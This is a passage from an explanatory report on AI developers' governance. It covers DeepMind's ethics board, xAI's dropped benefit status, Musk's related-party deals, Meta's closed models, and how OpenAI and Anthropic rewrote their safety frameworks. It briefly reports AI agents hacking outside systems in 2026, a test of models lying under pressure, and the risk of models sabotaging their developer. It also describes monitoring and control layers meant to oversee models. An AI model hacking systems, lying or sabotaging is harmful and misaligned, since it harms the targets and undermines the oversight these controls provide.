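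The evidence on this point is better for OpenAI, because Zico Kolter testified under oath about the delays his safety committee requested. No Anthropic trustee has given comparable testimony. The trust could publish a yearly account of the decisions it reviewed and the changes it requested, leaving out technical details that would be dangerous to release.

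## What happened to founding promises and conflicts at Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta?

No outside body can choose a majority of the directors who oversee Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, as OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust can at their companies. Google's founders control the shareholder votes at Google, Musk controls them at xAI, and Zuckerberg controls them at Meta. These companies' promises to the public therefore lasted only as long as those men and their managers wanted to keep them.

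### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. The Information reported the plan for a board the same month as the sale.

Google never published a list of the board's members. The New York Times and Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson both described a 2015 meeting at SpaceX that Musk attended. A few months later he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so one of the people advising on DeepMind's ethics became its competitor.

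The promise may have had legal force. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement" before the sale, which would put the board in charge of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Neither company has published the agreement. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so if Google broke this one, DeepMind's founders would have had to sue their own employer.

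### The attempts at legal independence

DeepMind's leaders then tried to get more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. They told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017, and in April 2021 told them the talks had ended without a deal.

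Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. A company that covers losses that large will usually want to keep the resulting technology. The Journal relied on people familiar with the talks, so its account of each side's motives is less certain than the outcome, which DeepMind's current legal position confirms. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit makes the Gemini models that Google builds into its products, so separating it would be much harder now.

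#### Who oversees a division?

Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, which owes its duties to Alphabet and its shareholders. DeepMind's British company has its own directors, but British law requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, and Google is ultimately its only member. The directors have no separate duty to the public that could justify defying Google.

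Google has internal councils that review risky research and products. The Journal reported that a council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Its members may give good advice and know far more than outsiders do, but to block a project they would have to refuse the people they work for. Alphabet's other shareholders can propose resolutions on AI, but Page and Brin can defeat those resolutions with their supervoting shares.

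Google also has a conflict of interest that an independent DeepMind would not have. It owns stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, which both compete with DeepMind, and it sells Anthropic computing power that DeepMind could use. Google's managers decide how to divide that computing power between Anthropic and DeepMind.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In them, it said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, or technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

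Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

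The revised principles still exclude unlawful uses, but many weapons are lawful. By 2026, an engineer who objected to a lawful weapons project could no longer cite a published company rule against it, as she could have in 2024. About 200 DeepMind employees made such an objection in May 2024, when they signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, Time reported that August.

No law required Google to keep the list, though a regulator might have acted if Google had advertised the pledge to customers while breaking it. Hassabis's part in the change matters because he had sought the ban on military use in 2014. His view of the world may have changed, as the blog post suggests, but he also runs a division of a company that sells computing to governments.

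### xAI's lost benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required it to publish an annual report on its public impact.

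xAI gave up that status in May 2024, when it was about a year old. It made no announcement, and the public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own mission.

The state's records are strong evidence of what xAI did and when, but not of why, and xAI gave no public reason. It may have wanted to avoid the paperwork or to make itself simpler for investors, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised far more money as PBCs. The duty was binding while it lasted, but a benefit corporation's owners can vote to end it, and Musk controlled xAI.

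xAI then changed owners twice on paper while Musk stayed in charge. In March 2025 it merged with X, his social media company, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business. Musk said that AI would need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply, and that SpaceX could launch data centres into space to use solar power. The promise to benefit society has no legal successor at SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation.

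### Musk's dealings between his companies

Altman's conflicts arise mostly because he owns stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. Musk runs companies that compete for the same chips, engineers and investment, and he decides which company gets them.

#### Chips and staff

In June 2024 CNBC reported on emails written at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. The emails showed that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI 12,000 advanced chips reserved for Tesla, worth more than $500 million. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them and that they would have sat in a warehouse.

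The emails are good evidence that the switch took place, because Nvidia's staff had no obvious reason to invent it. According to the emails, Tesla would receive chips from X's later orders in exchange, so the switch only delayed Tesla's chips. If Tesla's building wasn't ready, the delay may have done it very little harm. But Tesla's shareholders had to take Musk's word for that, and he owned a much larger share of xAI than of Tesla.

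In January 2024, when he had already founded xAI, Musk posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI unless he had about 25% of its votes. Otherwise, he wrote, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla.

A pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware that June. They alleged that Musk had breached his fiduciary duty by starting a competing AI company and that xAI had hired at least eleven people from Tesla. Because company officers generally may not take a business opportunity that belongs to the company, the shareholders asked the court to make Musk hand his xAI stake to Tesla. Musk's defenders can answer that Tesla makes cars and robots, not chatbots, and that engineers are free to change jobs. Musk had said that some of the engineers would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. The shareholders' allegations are not findings, and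 the remedy they seek has become harder to apply because SpaceX has since absorbed xAI.

#### Tesla's $2 billion

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on whether the company should invest in xAI. They cast about 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against, with another 473 million abstentions, which Tesla's rules count as votes against. Two months later, Tesla's board invested $2 billion in xAI, saying the partnership would help Tesla bring AI into physical products.

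Within weeks, SpaceX agreed to buy xAI. In March 2026 the US government cleared Tesla to convert its xAI investment into SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). Tesla received about 19 million shares, worth roughly $2.6 billion at the $135 offer price, which gave it a profit on paper. This gain would make it hard for a shareholder to show that Tesla had suffered a loss, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was properly made.

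#### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX's filings gave the first figures for many of these relationships. The table uses the *S-1/A*, SpaceX's amended registration statement of 3 June 2026, which updates the May version.

| Paid to | For | 2025 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, by SpaceX | Goods and services, mostly Cybertrucks in 2025 | $147 million | $4 million |
| Tesla, by xAI | Goods and services, mostly large batteries | $506 million | $303 million |
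| Valor Equity Partners, by xAI subsidiaries | Leases of computing equipment | $885 million | $1.9 billion |
| A security company Musk owns | Protection for Musk | $4 million | $2 million |
| Musk Industries, by xAI | Rent | $2 million | $1 million |

SpaceX said its own dealings with Tesla were on terms "no less favorable" to it than unaffiliated companies could generally get. It did not say this about xAI's dealings with Tesla, which totaled $1 billion between the start of 2024 and April 2026. That is about six times the total for SpaceX's own dealings with Tesla since the start of 2023. xAI may still have paid a fair price for Tesla's batteries, since Tesla sells the same ones to other customers.

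Some planned dealings between Musk's companies had no terms to disclose. Tesla and SpaceX want to build a chip factory, Terafab, and an AI system, Macrohard, together. Electrek (2026) reported that they had not settled who would pay, who would own the inventions or whether either company was committed. Musk could influence those terms at both companies.

#### The Valor leases

The largest related-party deals involve Antonio Gracias, a close friend of Musk who has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. His investment firm, Valor Equity Partners, leases AI chips to xAI under three agreements that require payments of $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments.

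Valor bought the chips from an xAI subsidiary and leased them back to it. SpaceX accounts for this as a "failed sale-leaseback", which means that xAI never really gave up control of the chips and Valor in effect lent it money secured by them. SpaceX therefore had to record the obligations as debt. It owed Valor about $9 billion at the end of March, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. The $20.2 billion in payments must cover the cost of the chips, and of any money Valor borrowed to buy them, before Valor makes a profit.

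Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, called the leases the worst related-party deal she had seen. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, noticed that SpaceX left out the usual assurance that the terms were fair. He said that if Valor was charging too much, the payments could be a "disguised dividend" to an insider. Neither SpaceX nor Valor answered Roytburg's questions.

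An omission in a filing is a reason to ask about the price, but not evidence that the price was bad. xAI was also a risky borrower that had issued secured debt at 12.5% interest, so an unrelated lender might have charged it a lot too.

SpaceX did not disclose whether Gracias recused himself. As a SpaceX director, he could not have recused himself from the first two leases, because xAI signed them in October 2025 and January 2026, before SpaceX owned it. The third lease dates from April 2026, when SpaceX owned xAI and Gracias was on its board, so his role in that lease and in the guarantees matters most.

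#### Who reviews the deals?

SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy when it listed, under which its audit committee would approve or reject related-party deals. Committee members with an interest in a deal would not be allowed to discuss it or vote on it. The policy came too late for the three leases.

The committee started with two members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Glein's investment firm, DFJ Growth, was among the buyers when Musk sold some of his holdings in March, according to filings Bloomberg Government described. Jurvetson used to sit on Tesla's board. Both count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which mainly concern a director's ties to the company he serves, so a long history with Musk's other businesses doesn't disqualify him.

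Ira Ehrenpreis chairs the committees that deal with Musk's pay at both Tesla and SpaceX. Musk will receive a billion SpaceX shares if the company reaches a series of market values and settles a million people on Mars, and another 302 million if it reaches similar values and builds vast data centres in space. Tesla has promised Musk a separate award that could be worth about $1 trillion. When Musk assigns an AI project to one company rather than the other, he may affect which award he earns.

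Musk can vote the 1.3 billion shares in his SpaceX awards before he earns them, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. He would control SpaceX without them, but they make his control harder to dilute. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, wrote to SpaceX in June to defend the principle of one share, one vote (CII, 2026).

Four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group told the SEC that the company had also failed to mention that xAI's co-founders had left after the takeover, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The group argued that their departure should have prompted SpaceX to consider whether xAI had lost value. Musk was on both sides of the sale, and if SpaceX paid too much for xAI, its other shareholders bore part of the cost.

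#### A merger with Tesla

Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger that would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion, and each has set up a committee of independent directors to negotiate. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* reports that Musk described himself as a "conflicted party" who can't take part. Glein and Roelof Botha lead for SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung lead for Tesla, according to Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*, which cites a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources. Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is not among the five.

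Musk has a conflict of interest in the merger because he owns about 36% of SpaceX but only nearly a fifth of Tesla, excluding options and unearned shares. If the merger terms shifted $10 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would lose about $2 billion on his Tesla shares and gain about $3.6 billion on his SpaceX shares, for a net gain of about $1.6 billion.

His recusal is only partial. He has publicly called a merger "a good idea", and SpaceX has said that a deal would need his approval, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). The SpaceX committee therefore knows what its controlling shareholder wants. Tesla's shareholders have a stronger safeguard, because holders of half of all its shares must vote in favour. The committees had not agreed by 3 December.

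Courts have examined a similar deal, Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity, made when Musk was the largest shareholder in both. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that Musk had been too involved in the deal process but that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's supreme court agreed. Shareholders needed years of litigation to learn whether the price was fair, though Musk's conflicts don't in themselves show that his companies cheat one another.

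### Meta's move away from open models

Meta never wrote a public mission into its charter. Its best-known promise about AI was to share it. From 2023 it released its Llama models with their weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone could run and modify them. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to open source. But Meta's licence restricted some uses and required very large companies to get permission, so many programmers disputed that Llama was open source.

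Zuckerberg gave both commercial and public-spirited reasons for sharing Meta's models. Meta didn't depend on selling access to models, and it wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's. In 2024 he also said that Meta might stop sharing models if their abilities made it irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

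Meta did not release the weights of its next flagship model, Muse Spark, when it launched the model in April 2026. It released an open model, Muse Glimmer, that August, so it has not stopped sharing models altogether. The change may be due to safety concerns or to money. Giving away a model makes less sense once a company is spending tens of billions of dollars a year to catch up with rivals that sell theirs. Zuckerberg's essays don't show which reason mattered more.

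#### Alexandr Wang and Scale AI

Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training models, led the model's development. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired Wang to run its new superintelligence laboratory. Scale said he would stay on its board. Meta had been disappointed by Llama 4 and wanted a leader who could recruit top researchers quickly.

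Wang had a conflict of interest whenever Meta chose a data supplier. He owed loyalty to Scale as one of its directors, and any Scale shares he kept would rise in value if Meta bought more from the company. Meta's own stake in Scale doesn't remove the conflict, because Meta would recover at most 49% of anything it overpaid.

Some evidence suggests that Meta did not simply favour Scale, as a self-interested buyer would be expected to. TechCrunch, relying on unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that Wang's laboratory was also using two of Scale's competitors, Surge and Mercor, and that some researchers thought their data was better than Scale's. Meta disputed that Scale's data had quality problems.

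Other developers worried that Scale, which had worked for Google and OpenAI, might know what those companies' unreleased models were being trained to do. Reuters reported within days of the deal that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with Scale. Meta has not published rules on Wang's involvement in its purchases from Scale. Under the SEC's Item 404, Meta would have to describe large purchases in which he had a material interest only if he counts as an executive officer, which depends on his role in making company policy rather than on his title.

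### Which promises were binding?

| Promise | Legal force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics board for DeepMind, 2014 | Reportedly a contract, never published | Google never named the members; its own executives review the work |
| Independence for DeepMind | None; the two sides never agreed terms | Talks ended in 2021 |
| No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance, 2018 | Public statement | Google deleted it in February 2025 and explained why |
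| xAI's duty to benefit society, 2023 | Binding under Nevada law | xAI dropped it in May 2024 without an announcement |
| Open release of Meta's models | Public statement, with exceptions | Meta closed its flagship model in 2026 but still shares others |

The public could see non-binding promises end more easily than binding ones. Anyone could compare Google's old principles with its new ones, or see that Meta had not released Muse Spark's weights. But xAI's legal duty had been gone for more than a year before the press noticed, and outsiders still can't read DeepMind's agreement. A legal promise protects the public only if someone outside the company can see it and has the right to enforce it.

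## What did the companies promise to disclose about safety, and how did they rewrite the promises?

All five developers have promised the public some account of how dangerous their models are and what they will do about it. Most of these promises were voluntary, and no regulator enforces them as such. The companies wrote many of them themselves, so they could rewrite them. OpenAI rewrote its promises in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, both in ways that let them consider what their competitors do.

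### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). xAI, then newly founded, did not take part.

The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to publish a report with every significant new public model. Companies now usually call this report a system card or model card. It should describe the safety tests the company ran, the model's main limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

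The commitment covers only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a model is released. Under the first reading, a company that released a model in 2025 that was far better than GPT-4 but slightly worse than a rival's latest would have to publish a report, while under the second it would not. The named examples favour the first reading, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue for the second. When more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) used a different test for them, comparing a new model with the same company's best existing one.

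The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered much the same issues. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the text did not specify who would audit them or hold them to account.

The next set of promises was more demanding. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations including all five developers promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also agreed to:

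- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds
- tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information
- explain publicly any change in their approach, and the reasons for it

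Anthropic and OpenAI each published a safety framework in 2023. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI counted its existing framework towards the Seoul promise. Google DeepMind published its first framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the companies promised to let outsiders check more of their work. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its models and safeguards. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

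OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study how AI models behave. The announcement also covers how to resolve disputes, when assessors may publish, which conflicts of interest they must disclose and how long they must wait before certain other work. The waiting period matters because an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient.

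On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Trump. It asks each company for four layers of control, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
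2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives both sets of findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes clauses that contain no deadline and under which the auditor's findings go to the board rather than the public. At xAI, that board is presumably SpaceX's, and Musk can elect a majority of it.

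| Promise | Which of the five made it | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Publish a safety report on each significant new model within scope | With each release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | All five | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks exceed its thresholds | Framework due by February 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Let outside researchers assess models and safeguards from inside the company | OpenAI named its first four in November |
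| White House accord, September 2026 | All five | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No deadline |

### How to judge a promise

Four questions help to distinguish a promise that constrains a company from one that mainly sounds good: whether the duty is specific, whether it has a date, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it is hard to change. The table applies them to the promise to publish a framework before the Paris summit and the accord's promise of an outside auditor.

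| Question | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Accord: work with an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Yes. The company must publish a document on severe risks, with thresholds | Partly. The clause describes the auditor's task but not the access or the test methods |
| Does it have a date? | Yes, February 2025 | No |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes, by looking for the document | Only if the company reveals who the auditor is and what it found |
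| Is it hard to change? | Fairly. No company can rewrite the joint text alone | Hardly. A company can narrow the auditor's work without touching the text |

A promise can be specific and easy to check and still require very little. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would meet that limit.

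The Seoul promise also leaves the quality of the framework to the company. A company could meet the deadline by publishing a poor one, so the wording of each framework, and any change to it, is important.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to wait

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If Anthropic lacked those safeguards, it had to wait, even if competitors such as OpenAI or Google went ahead.

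Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates its recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. For AI that could greatly speed up AI research, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even a team backed by a major state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that level include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. These measures may not be enough to make that case, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

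Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and... | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or it loses its lead |
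| strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| at least one close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody can tell | No |

Under the conditions in the first two rows, a single careless rival close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both duties, as the last row shows. That situation is also the most likely one, because Amodei himself has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and outsiders struggle to verify any company's safeguards.

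In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and state whether it thought the benefits justified the risks. It would also publish safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress toward them. If it relied heavily on the argument that rivals were creating similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report. An outside expert would have to review a report only if it covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the risk.

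These duties are more specific than the old promise and easier to check. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report appeared within six months, while the old promise depended on Anthropic's own judgment of what risk was acceptable. But a company can meet all the new duties and still release a model it considers dangerous, as long as it explains why.

Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, which is all the notice the policy requires. The board must approve changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust cannot veto them. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the trust's position slightly. According to Anthropic's version log, version 3.2 gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

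Small edits can matter too. On 14 May 2025, in a revision it called minor, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its stricter security standard required it to guard against. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. The old requirement may well have been impossible for any company to meet, but narrowing it just before it applied invites the suspicion that Anthropic did so to meet the launch date. The public knows about the change because Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online and posted a marked-up comparison for this revision. It did not post one for version 3.0, though such a complete rewrite would have been hard to mark up.

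### How OpenAI made room for a rival's release

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" or "critical" after safeguards, or keep developing one that still rated "critical".

The April 2025 version has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and while it is still developing one with Critical capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

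OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can invoke it only after a rival has released something dangerous, and until OpenAI does so, its ordinary duties apply. Anthropic has no duty to delay if a careless rival is close. The weakness in OpenAI's clause is that its own management decides, on the advice of an internal safety group, whether overall risk would increase.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had mostly written in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. A company that revises its limits as it reaches them deserves some suspicion, although by then it also knows far more about the danger than it did when it wrote them.

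OpenAI said it was making its rules stricter. Besides the pause in training, its new monitoring increased the computing it needed by about 20%, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president, said staff whose training runs did not meet the new requirements would have to wait "as long as it takes to get there", Business Today reported in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, still using the thresholds in the document it was rewriting.

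In late July, a few weeks before it announced the rewrite of the framework, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had assessed the most extreme risks, and divided its work among other teams (*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). This did not necessarily weaken the framework, but no single team now has the same responsibility for it.

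| Rewrite | Old duty | New duty | Notice | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Don't release models rated above "medium" after safeguards | Put safeguards in place at two levels, adjustable if a rival releases a risky model | Published as a finished text | Requirements should respond to outside developments |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations; otherwise publish plans and risk reports | None; published on the day it took effect | Stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in front |
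| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | The April 2025 framework | Stricter monitoring and earlier safeguards, by OpenAI's description | Announced while OpenAI was still writing it | Models were reaching thresholds from 2023 |

### Similar exceptions at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. The February version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one developer adopts them. Google DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This reservation came a year before Anthropic's rewrite and drew far less public argument, perhaps because Google DeepMind had never promised as firmly to stop.

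In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model would not qualify if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

### Should a safety promise give way to competition?

The companies have two good arguments for revising their promises. The first is that they wrote the early ones when nobody knew how to measure the dangers, and holding a company to a rule it now knows is mistaken would make nobody safer. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. By 2024 it had decided that the capability level it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, so it made reaching that level a trigger for more tests instead. It also found that testing every three months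 led teams to test often rather than well.

The second argument is that one company may not reduce the total risk by stopping on its own. Suppose two companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. One withholds its model, while the other releases its own with weak safeguards. An attacker uses the released model, and the careful company loses money and influence it could have used for safety.

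This argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. Stopping OpenAI's test would have prevented the Hugging Face attack whatever Google or Anthropic were doing. In its policy, Anthropic treats sabotage by its own models as a separate danger and says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard there. But the two conditions for a delay apply equally to dangers that a rival could cause anyway and dangers that only Anthropic's own system would create.

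The argument against revising a safety promise is that the promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and competition is the main thing that makes it hard. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". If Anthropic had always meant to stop only when others did, the commenter argued, it could have said so from the start. People may have joined the company, invested in it or opposed stricter laws partly because they believed the old version.

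If two companies each promise to wait only when the other is careful, both can keep their promises and go on racing. The same promises could in principle lead each company to match the other's caution, as Anthropic hopes, but only if each can see that the other's safeguards are real. Embedded evaluators could give one company credible evidence about another's safeguards, which makes them more important than they first appear.

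Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences competitors is another reason to value a promise that one company makes alone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that rivals become much more interested in a responsible practice after losing recruits to Anthropic because of it. If Amodei is right, an unconditional promise to wait does more good than the delay itself, because it also puts pressure on other companies to make one. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race to stay near the front also encourages everyone else to go faster.

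Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, with no exception for competition. The commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its change. It is debatable whether that permission covers dropping this central promise, and no court or regulator is responsible for deciding.

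Both companies now say that legislation is needed. OpenAI has written that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". On 30 November 2026 it called for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A rule that binds every developer would remove the best argument for the exceptions, but until one exists, the companies can decide for themselves how cautious to be.

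### What Amodei promised when Anthropic went public

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported.

Amodei promised to pause whenever safety requires it. Read literally, that promise restores much of what the February policy removed. It has no exception for a careless rival and still applies if Anthropic loses its lead. It is also compatible with the policy, which requires a pause in two circumstances and allows one in any other. Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1, in April, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

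Judged by the four questions, though, his statement is a weaker promise than the policy. It has no date and no test for "confidence", and outsiders cannot see whether he has it. Amodei could also abandon his pledge without telling anyone, whereas a change to the policy needs the board's approval and Anthropic must publish the change.

Eleven days later, he gave some evidence that he meant it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models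 more capable.

Anthropic appears to have chosen this delay without waiting for its competitors. This goes further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic would carry out alone.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original start date and only the company will decide when its security work is good enough for training to begin. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before the listing. But Tech Trenches also notes that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Anthropic would be liable for a false statement in the prospectus, so it probably did postpone something. An embedded evaluator could confirm the rest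 by recording the planned date, the security work still outstanding and the day training starts.

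## Did the companies disclose what they had promised?

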